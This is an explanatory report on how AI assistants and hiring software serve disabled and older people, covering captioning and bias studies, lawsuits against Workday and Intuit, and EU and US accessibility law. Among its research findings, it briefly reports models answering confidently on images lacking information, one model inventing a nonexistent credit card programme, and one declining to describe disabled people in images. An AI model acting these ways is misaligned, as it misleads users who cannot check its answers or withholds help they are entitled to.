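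A chatbot could give every user both mouse and keyboard steps, but that would lengthen answers that blind users already find too long. It could instead remember which users are blind. Participants in the study by Dey and colleagues liked it when a tool had information about their needs, but worried about how much it kept. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) examines what disabled people tell assistants and what the assistants then do with the information. An accessibility setting that users can see and switch off would avoid most of the privacy problem.

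### Describing blind people's photographs

Developers have known since at least 2019 that image software makes more errors on blind people's photographs. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was still true of recent models. They used pictures of household products from VizWiz, a public collection of photographs by blind people. They kept only pictures in which they could confirm the product themselves, so no model failed merely because the product was impossible to identify.

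The researchers checked 7,436 captions by hand. To count as correct, a caption had to give the product, brand and variety, where these were known:

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| One flaw | 460 | 83% | 78% | 56% | 49% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69% | 66% | 36% | 28% |

The two commercial models were nearly perfect on clear photographs, but even the better one failed on three in ten photographs with several flaws, such as blur combined with poor framing. Flawed photographs are also common. Those with an obvious flaw outnumbered flawless ones by about two to one in the part of the collection the researchers chose from.

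The scoring was strict. A caption that identified a box of Lemonhead candy but missed "& Friends" counted as wrong, though few buyers would care. But missing details were also the error that blind people reported most often in the researchers' survey of 86 users. One person was told "beans" but not which kind. Another got canned peaches instead of canned pears, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. Newer models have replaced the four tested and may handle blur better.

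Better photographs would also help, but 67% of the people who answered a question about the process said taking a good one was the hardest part. Apps such as Be My AI can report that a picture is poor, but users often couldn't tell whether to change the light, the angle or the distance. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed. One explained that many users had been blind since birth and that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". Participants in the foundation's survey asked for spoken directions such as "move the phone left", which would be more useful.

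Household products are also a fairly easy subject. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a test in which researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh asked blind and partially sighted people what they needed, then tried 13 freely available models on those tasks. Most of the models struggled to read braille from a photograph, and they recognised everyday objects more reliably than the assistive devices that many blind people use. Ordinary image tests rarely include braille or assistive devices, so a developer could get excellent scores without discovering these problems.

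### Why the same error can cost one user more

One participant in the foundation's survey used AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine. The output was "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant noticed the error because the tube contained cream, not tablets. If the AI had given the wrong number of daily applications instead, they would have had no reason to doubt it.

Hanuschock and Silverman found that 21% of blind and low-vision people who used image descriptions had been hurt by a mistake, compared with 9% of sighted users. For captions, the figures were 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users, 12% of hearing users with other disabilities, and 4% of non-disabled users. The report prints 15% for the second group, but its count of 57 out of 473 people gives 12%. The mistakes included a wrong date for a citizenship ceremony.

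These figures do not show that each use is riskier for a blind or deaf person. Blind people used image descriptions far more often than sighted people did, so they had more chances to encounter a harmful mistake. They also used the descriptions for more serious tasks, such as reading medical information. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users comes from only 54 people.

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) reports a more direct test of whether users notice errors. Twelve blind and low-vision people received a phone app and 15 groceries, and judged whether the app named each item correctly. On average they caught 49% of its errors, and they did no better on a second attempt. Touch and weight helped them tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes, but not Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. When they accepted a wrong answer, they felt certain or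 very certain 84% of the time.

Suppose a blind person and a sighted person each use an assistant to read 1,000 labels, and it gets 5% wrong for both. The blind person notices half of the errors, as in the experiment. The experiment had no sighted group, so assume that the sighted person, who can glance at the label, notices 95%:

Unnoticed errors = labels × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Blind user: 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.50) = 25

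Sighted user: 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95) = 2.5

Suppose a blind user and a sighted user each ask an assistant 500 questions about photographs, and it answers 5% of them wrong for both. If the sighted user catches 90% of the errors and the blind user catches none, the sighted user acts on an average of 2.5 wrong answers and the blind user on 25. An audit that compared only error rates would find the product fair, even though the blind user acts on ten times as many wrong answers. To make the two users' results equal, the assistant's error rate for the blind user would have to fall to 0.5%. If blurred photographs instead doubled that user's error rate from 5% to 10%, the blind user would act on 50 wrong answers, 20 times as many as the sighted user. An older person who can read large print but not the directions on a medicine bottle would act on more wrong answers than the sighted user but fewer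 than the blind user.

A company can reduce the harm by lowering the assistant's error rate or by helping users detect errors. By the same formula, raising the blind user's detection rate from 50% to 75% would halve the unnoticed errors, just as halving the error rate would. An assistant could help by reporting when a picture is too blurred to read reliably. The researchers whose work Hildebrandt describes tested for this with pictures and videos that didn't contain enough information for an answer, and the models often gave a confident answer anyway.

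People could check more answers with someone who can see, but they would lose some of the independence and privacy that made AI attractive. More than half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed rarely or never did so. Over 45% said they mostly or always relied on AI alone to read medication labels, despite warnings from several of the tools. A human helper can also misread a label, but Dey and colleagues note that a relative may sound unsure, and the user can ask them to look again. For many users, however, the relevant comparison is with having no help at that moment, so the unequal risk is a reason to make assistants more accurate and clearer about uncertainty rather than to withhold them.

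### Correct answers that leave too much out

A user may also fail to notice what an answer omits. In *Q&A or Document-Based?*, Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues (2026) invented two fictional worlds and described each in 25 linked documents. Sixteen blind and low-vision people explored one world by reading the documents and the other by questioning a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then mapped what they had learned and used it to make decisions.

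The researchers saw no invented answers from the chatbot, but participants looked at fewer documents when using it, produced smaller maps with more mistakes, and were less able to apply what they knew. Many still preferred the chatbot and often believed they had learned more from it.

The study didn't include sighted people, who might make the same misjudgement. The documents were unusually accessible, with raised diagrams that spoke when touched. On an ordinary website full of unlabelled images, a chatbot could easily be the better choice. The result is mainly a warning to anyone who plans to offer blind customers a chatbot instead of fixing the documents.

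### Does mentioning a disability make answers worse?

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), who work at Oracle, created a paired-prompt test called *AccessEval*. They wrote 234 questions with GPT-4o's help, then adapted each one to nine types of disability. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became a question about children with vision impairments. They put all the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

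Software scored how positive each answer sounded and how favourably it portrayed people. Another language model rated its quality, including accuracy and completeness, from 1 to 10. The researchers then counted how often the disability version scored at least 5% lower:

| Disability mentioned | Less positive tone | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67% | 42% |
| Mobility | 62% | 42% |
| Speech | 60% | 48% |
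| Vision | 52% | 37% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 44% | 37% |

These percentages show how often answers got worse, not by how much. If mentioning a disability made no difference and scores varied at random, nearly half of the second answers would still score lower. The 67% for hearing is well above that level, while the 44% for mental health is no evidence of a harsher tone. Chance would produce a smaller share for quality, because many pairs would tie on a ten-point scale. The comparison would be much clearer if the main results included the share of answers that improved.

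A lower score can have causes other than prejudice. Advice on teaching a blind child requires more specialised knowledge, and words such as "impairment" can lead software that scores tone to rate a helpful answer as negative.

The specific errors are more convincing evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, suggested wheelchair access for people with visual impairments and screen readers for people with hearing impairments. One answer recommended a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy when a question mentioned a disability, but their tone and portrayal of people were no better. All the models are now old, so the test is weak evidence of how often current ones make such mistakes.

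A newer test, *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), looks for answers that treat disabled people like children. It pairs each of 500 questions with 26 statements disclosing a disability and puts them to five models, which gives 65,000 pairs of answers. Because the underlying question stays the same, a difference is easier to blame on the disclosure. The test also measures the size of a decline:

Drop = 1 − (score with disclosure / score without it)

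If a feature of the answer scores 10 without the disclosure and 6 with it, the drop is 0.4. But the method counts any improvement as zero, so random differences between answers would push the average drop above zero even if disclosure had no effect. Sending the question twice without the disclosure and comparing the two answers would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that mentioning a disability led many models that describe images to write more and to make unsupported guesses about what a person could do. On its measure of such guesses, where higher is worse, GPT-4o scored 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41. But GPT-4o scored 42 for avoiding an answer, while the other two scored 2 or less. Training a model to avoid stereotypes may therefore make it decline to describe disabled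 people at all, which is little help to a blind person who wants to know what is in a family photograph.

### What chatbots assume about older people

Chatbots seem to be less careful about age than about gender. In *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) summarise their interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Jasper and Perplexity about fictional users. The chatbots often declined to guess a user's gender and warned about bias, but readily guessed the same user's age. They linked youth with creativity and digital skill, and old age with tradition and limitation. They offered younger users "tips", and older users "assistance", simpler explanations and health advice.

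Stereotypes like this are easy to miss because they sound kind. An example is the title of a study of stories written by language models, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026). It praises Margaret but implies that eagerness is surprising at her age.

Models can lean the other way when asked directly about age. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, then reversed the question. All ten firmly rejected the claim that younger workers were better, and nine leaned towards older workers overall, though mostly by a small margin. The two findings are compatible, because a model may have learned to reject openly ageist statements and still assume that an older person needs a simpler answer when the question isn't about age.

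Belotti and colleagues' interviews can reveal such assumptions but not how common they are, and the users in them were imaginary. Neither study shows that real older people get less accurate or less complete answers. Simpler wording might suit one 74-year-old but irritate another who spent 40 years as an engineer. Researchers could test whether age lowers the quality of answers by using paired prompts on technical and medical subjects and checking whether the answers given to the older user leave out facts or options.

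## Who has been shut out, and what does the law require?

Some employers and public bodies use software to judge applicants, who can't ignore a rejection the way they could ignore bad advice from a chatbot. Applicants may never learn that software was involved. Several have taken such cases to courts or regulators, but most of their claims are still unproved. The claims depend largely on laws written with buildings, websites and human managers in mind.

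### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software, including tools that compare job applications with vacancies, and more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. He sued Workday in 2023. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), he and four other plaintiffs argue that the tools learned from biased data or copied employers' past discrimination by race, age and disability.

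Workday's customers make the hiring decisions, so the court had to decide whether applicants could sue Workday itself. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent" if they had given Workday their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, supported the agent theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) expects the ruling to expand AI vendors' liability significantly.

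In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. At that stage Mobley only had to allege plausibly that Workday applied a common system to all of them, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes is a low bar. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

In the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that the software can weed people out using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss this claim in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday replied that the lawsuit's claims are false, that its tools make no hiring decisions, and that they assess only qualifications, not "protected traits like race, age, or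 disability". That doesn't fully answer the claim about proxies, because software can penalise an applicant for a year spent in hospital without having any data on disability.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the court papers. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored, sorted or screened most of the 15,000 people. It also says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature. Of the employers, 112 had switched it on and nearly 500 had not.

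The comparison is less informative than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. Suppose older applicants get an interview 4% of the time when the feature is off and 2% of the time when it is on. The feature would have halved their chances, but the share reporting rejection or silence would rise only from 96% to 98%. Only the actual interview rates by age could show the difference.

The plaintiffs don't have those rates. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. This seriously weakens the age claim as it stands. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027, and if she agrees with Workday, the 15,000 would have to sue individually. No court has yet ruled whether the software discriminates.

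### A deaf applicant's video interview

The second American case concerns D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman. She had done seasonal work for the financial software company Intuit since 2019, with good reviews and bonuses, and her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Deaf woman alleges AI bias in video interview process* (2025). Intuit had her take an automated video interview on HireVue's platform, then turned her down.

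In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups complained on behalf of D.K. to the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. They allege that parts of the interview had no subtitles and that Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person. According to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025), she then received feedback, allegedly generated by AI, advising her to "practice active listening". The groups also say in the complaint (ACLU, 2025) that D.K. speaks with a deaf accent and that HireVue's system was unlikely to recognise such speech accurately.

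Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview. If that is right, the claim about speech recognition may fail, but the claims about subtitles and captions could still succeed. A deaf applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether software or a manager scores the answers. The EEOC keeps such complaints confidential, so outsiders may not learn what it concludes unless somebody sues or publishes the result.

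### Tests of AI on job applications

An experiment can isolate the effect of a disability more easily than a lawsuit can. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington asked GPT-4 to rank two CVs for a real research job. The CVs were the same except that one added four disability-related achievements, including a scholarship and an award. The researchers made six such versions, for different disabilities, and had GPT-4 compare each with the original ten times.

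GPT-4 ranked the CV with the extra achievements first in only a quarter of the 60 comparisons, even though those achievements should have helped. When the researchers instructed it to avoid ableism, it ranked that CV first in 37 of the 60. The instruction made no difference for depression, where that CV still came first in only two of ten attempts.

This was a small test on one person's CV, one job and a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The original CV lacked the four items and had no equally good ones unrelated to disability in their place, so some of the effect could come from the kind of achievement rather than the disability it implied. Still, it is hard to see why a scholarship would make an applicant less suitable.

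Later tests have covered more models and a wider range of applicants. *ABLEIST* (2025), by Mahika Phutane and colleagues, tested six models on 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied disability, gender, nationality and caste. The models used more stereotypes when writing about disabled candidates, for instance by treating them as inspirational or as a way to make a company look diverse. The test measured language, so it doesn't show how many of those candidates would have lost the job.

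Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced in the CVs it wrote, and rated older men's applications as better. The *BiasLab* test found that most models tended to favour older workers when asked directly. Language models may therefore not have the bias against older applicants that the Workday plaintiffs allege. But employers use many kinds of software, and a tool trained on a company's past hiring could produce quite different results from a chatbot.

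### When a camera rejects a face

Some people fail an identity check before anyone considers their application. In October 2025, Wired reported on several people with facial differences who had trouble with these checks. One of them, Autumn Gardiner, has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the facial muscles. When she went to change the name on her Connecticut driving licence after getting married, the office's system repeatedly rejected her photograph while other people watched. She described it as a machine telling her she did not have a human face.

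Face verification software usually finds a face in the picture, locates features such as the eyes and mouth, then turns the face into numbers and compares them with those from an earlier picture. If it can't find the face or its features, it has nothing to compare, so relaxing the standard for a match will not help. Some systems also require people to blink or turn their heads to prove they are not holding up a photograph, which can exclude people with facial paralysis.

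These accounts show that the failure happens, but not how often. The remedy doesn't depend on knowing the rate. An office can have staff check the person's documents, and an online service can offer the same check by video call or in person.

### France's benefits algorithm

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, uses an algorithm to score households and choose which to investigate for overpayments. Nobody buys or chooses this public system, but the evidence about it is unusually direct because La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions. The group reported in 2023 that receiving a disability allowance while working was among the characteristics that raised a household's score. In October 2024 it joined Amnesty International and other organisations in challenging the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

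CNAF has defended the system as a way to find errors in payments. Disabled workers may well have more errors in their records, because the state's rules for combining the allowance with wages are complicated. But even an accurate algorithm puts an extra burden on disabled people if the state investigates them more often for getting those rules wrong.

### What each law covers

Most accessibility laws concern the interface. The laws that reach a model's accuracy mostly apply to jobs and other important decisions, which leaves out much of what consumers use:

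| Law | Who must comply | Interface | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that sell listed products and services | Yes | No, but speech can't be the only means of control |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly makers of systems for hiring, benefits and other listed uses | Yes | Yes, but without a limit on gaps between groups |
| ADA, employment | Employers with at least 15 staff | Yes | Yes, if a hiring test screens out disabled people |
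| ADA, services | State and local governments, businesses open to the public | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Section 508 | US federal agencies | Yes | No, but speech can't be the only means of control |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employers with at least 20 staff | No | Only through its effect on jobs |

The European Accessibility Act (EAA) has applied to new products and services since 28 June 2025. It covers computers, phones, e-books, banking and online shopping, among other things. Companies outside the EU must comply if they have customers there. The act exempts companies with fewer than 10 staff and revenue below €2 million, according to *EAA* (Wilson, 2026), a review by the accessibility consultancy TetraLogical. The review also reports that the WCAG version used to judge compliance is moving from 2.1 to 2.2. The act covers a shop's chatbot as part of the shop. It does not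 list general-purpose chatbots by name, but the pages that sell subscriptions to them may count as online shopping.

If a product covered by the act uses speech, it must also offer another means of control. A device that responds only to voice would break this rule, but one that also has buttons could comply even if it got four out of five of a user's words wrong.

**The EU's AI Act** goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must meet the EAA's accessibility requirements, train them on sufficiently representative data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also tell the organisations that use a system how well it performs for particular groups. This comes close to requiring a disaggregated evaluation, although the act sets no maximum error rate and does not require error rates to be equal across groups.

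Screening job applicants and making decisions about public benefits count as high-risk uses, but ordinary voice assistants and music recommenders do not. The act also excludes software that only verifies people's identity from this category, so the kind of check Gardiner failed would normally be exempt from these duties. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and most other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

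**The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)** has separate parts for employment, government services and private businesses. The employment part requires reasonable accommodation, such as the captions D.K. asked for. It also bars selection tests that tend to screen out disabled people unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. If an applicant has impaired hearing, sight or speech, the employer must choose and run its tests so that they measure the skill in question and not the impairment. Congress wrote that provision in 1990, but it fits automated interviews well, because a transcript that garbles a deaf applicant's answers reflects her accent rather than her fitness to manage.

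In 2024, the Justice Department adopted a rule that requires the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA. The first deadline was 24 April 2026, but four days before it the department published *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), which delayed it. Governments that serve at least 50,000 people now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller governments and special districts have until 26 April 2028.

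The department conceded that it had "overestimated the capabilities" of these governments. Part of the problem was that automated repair tools are not yet reliable enough, especially for complex educational material, according to Duane Morris' *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Digital Accessibility Deadlines One Year*. The delay affects only the technical standard. Governments must still meet an older duty to communicate effectively with disabled people, which could require accuracy in some cases. For example, a city could violate that duty if it put unchecked AI captions on an emergency broadcast and they gave the wrong street names.

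Private businesses have no equivalent technical rule, though Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) notes that the department may draw on the Title II rule for a future proposal. Courts disagree about when the ADA covers a website, and some require a connection to a physical shop or office. Nakata's *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (2026) says the outcome of a web accessibility case depends on where the plaintiff files it.

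Age-discrimination law gives the least protection to people using consumer products. The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, but only at work, and it gives them no right to accommodation. EU law also bans age discrimination in employment but has no general ban covering goods and services. An 80-year-old whose bank's voice assistant can't understand her therefore usually has to rely on disability law and show that she is disabled.

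Two US federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, can't sue under this act over a neutral practice that happens to harm older people. The court in Mobley's case has let such a claim go ahead, so the question could eventually reach a higher court.

### How well does the US government follow its own rule?

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. This gives software companies a strong commercial reason to improve their interfaces and publish conformance reports like the one Google issued for Gemini. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 19 November 2026 that agencies often don't comply.

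GAO staff posed as members of the public and told 23 agencies about accessibility problems on their websites. According to GAO's *Federal Accessibility*, 14 agencies fixed the problem and nine did not. The nine included the Social Security Administration, whose users are mostly older or disabled people. *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (Will, 2026) reports that 19 of the 23 had not replied as of May 2026. At least ten agencies must therefore have fixed a problem without telling the person who reported it, so a real user would not have known to try again.

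The GAO warns that its results don't necessarily represent how each agency handles all feedback. But other figures suggest many agencies don't look for problems. In a 2025 survey that the GAO cites, 60 agencies said they had tested about 37% of their public websites, 5% of their software and 4% of their hardware in the past year. An earlier review, described in FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*, rated agencies' overall alignment with Section 508 at 1.96 on a 5-point scale.

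Of the three departments the GAO examined closely, Homeland Security generally followed good practice. The Department of Agriculture was using a 12-year-old policy. The Department of Housing and Urban Development lost its accessibility staff in 2025, and its officials thought it "very likely" that teams had developed technology without testing it. These are failures in ordinary web work, and fixing them requires no advance in AI. If agencies can't reliably test forms and menus, they are unlikely to find out whether a chatbot's answers are equally useful to everyone.

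### Who enforces the law?

The clearest European ruling so far is against the grocery retailer Carrefour. Two associations for disabled people, ApiDV and Droit Pluriel, took four French retailers to court over websites that blind people could not use. In June 2026 a court in Caen gave Carrefour six months to make its website and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay, according to TIC's en la Web's *El 71% de accesibilidad no te salva* (2026).

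Carrefour argued that it already met 71% of France's accessibility standard, about twice its score three years earlier. The court held that the law requires a result, not just an effort. That makes sense for a shop, where a customer who can complete most of the steps may still be unable to pay. The six months end in December 2026. The penalty is about €182,500 for a full year, which is tiny for a company of Carrefour's size, so the publicity and the risk of further cases probably matter more.

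The case against Auchan failed for a different reason. Wilson reports that its website fell short in nine of the 13 areas that disabled testers assessed. But the court applied an older French law that covers only companies with revenue of at least €250 million, and the Auchan business in the case earns less. The associations have appealed, arguing that the court should have used the EAA's much lower threshold.

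Regulators are moving more slowly than the associations. France's consumer protection authority has begun checking online shops and expects its first results in early 2027 (Deboisière, 2026, *Accessibilité numérique*). In the United States, the Labor Department has no plans to restart routine audits of whether federal contractors follow disability rules (Newhouse, 2026, *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules*). The Federal Trade Commission penalized accessiBe for false advertising, not for inaccessible websites.

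Under the ADA, disabled people can sue governments and businesses themselves, and a defendant that loses may have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. But someone who sues a business under the ADA can win only an order to fix the problem, not compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to national authorities but does not itself create a right to sue.

Some American states and cities regulate AI in hiring. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI. New York City requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. However, the audit compares applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can pass it without anyone checking how the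 tool treats older or disabled people.

### Why an unlabelled button is easier to prove than a bad error rate

A blind customer who finds an unlabelled button can save the page's code. An expert can show that the button fails a published criterion, and the defendant can repeat the test and get the same result. The customer does not need to know who else uses the site or why the developer made the mistake.

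Someone who suspects that a hiring tool favours other groups needs records of how it treated many people. Courts often ask whether a difference in selection rates is too large to be due to chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the rate for everyone, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. A z of about 2 or more is usually good evidence of a real difference. Suppose a tool advances 10% of non-disabled applicants and 7% of disabled ones. With 8,000 applicants, 400 of them disabled, z is just under 2. With 400 applicants, 20 of them disabled, z is only about 0.4, and the plaintiffs would probably lose on this evidence even if the tool were biased.

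Plaintiffs also need to know which applicants were disabled, and many applicants don't say. Age is easier to establish, but as the Workday papers show, the data a company hands over may not include it. Even then, the statistics prove only that outcomes differed. A defendant can answer that the groups had different qualifications, that a recruiter made the final choice, or that it has since replaced the model.

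No law sets a maximum error rate for consumer voice assistants, so a plaintiff could prove that one gets 60% of his words wrong and still be unable to name a rule it breaks. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Private plaintiffs can still bring these cases, but with less help from the government.

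Disabled applicants have one legal advantage over older ones. The ADA forbids tests that screen out an individual because of a disability, so a single person can win without statistics about a group. D.K. would not need data on 400 other deaf applicants. If software did transcribe and score her answers, comparing its transcript with a recording of her interview could show whether it had transcribed her accurately.

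The refusal to provide captions is even easier to prove, because the only evidence needed is her request and Intuit's reply. The same approach could work for other products. A customer with dysarthria may be unable to show that a bank's speech recogniser is unlawfully inaccurate, but he can show that it failed to recognise his speech, that he asked for another way to reach his account, and that the bank offered none.
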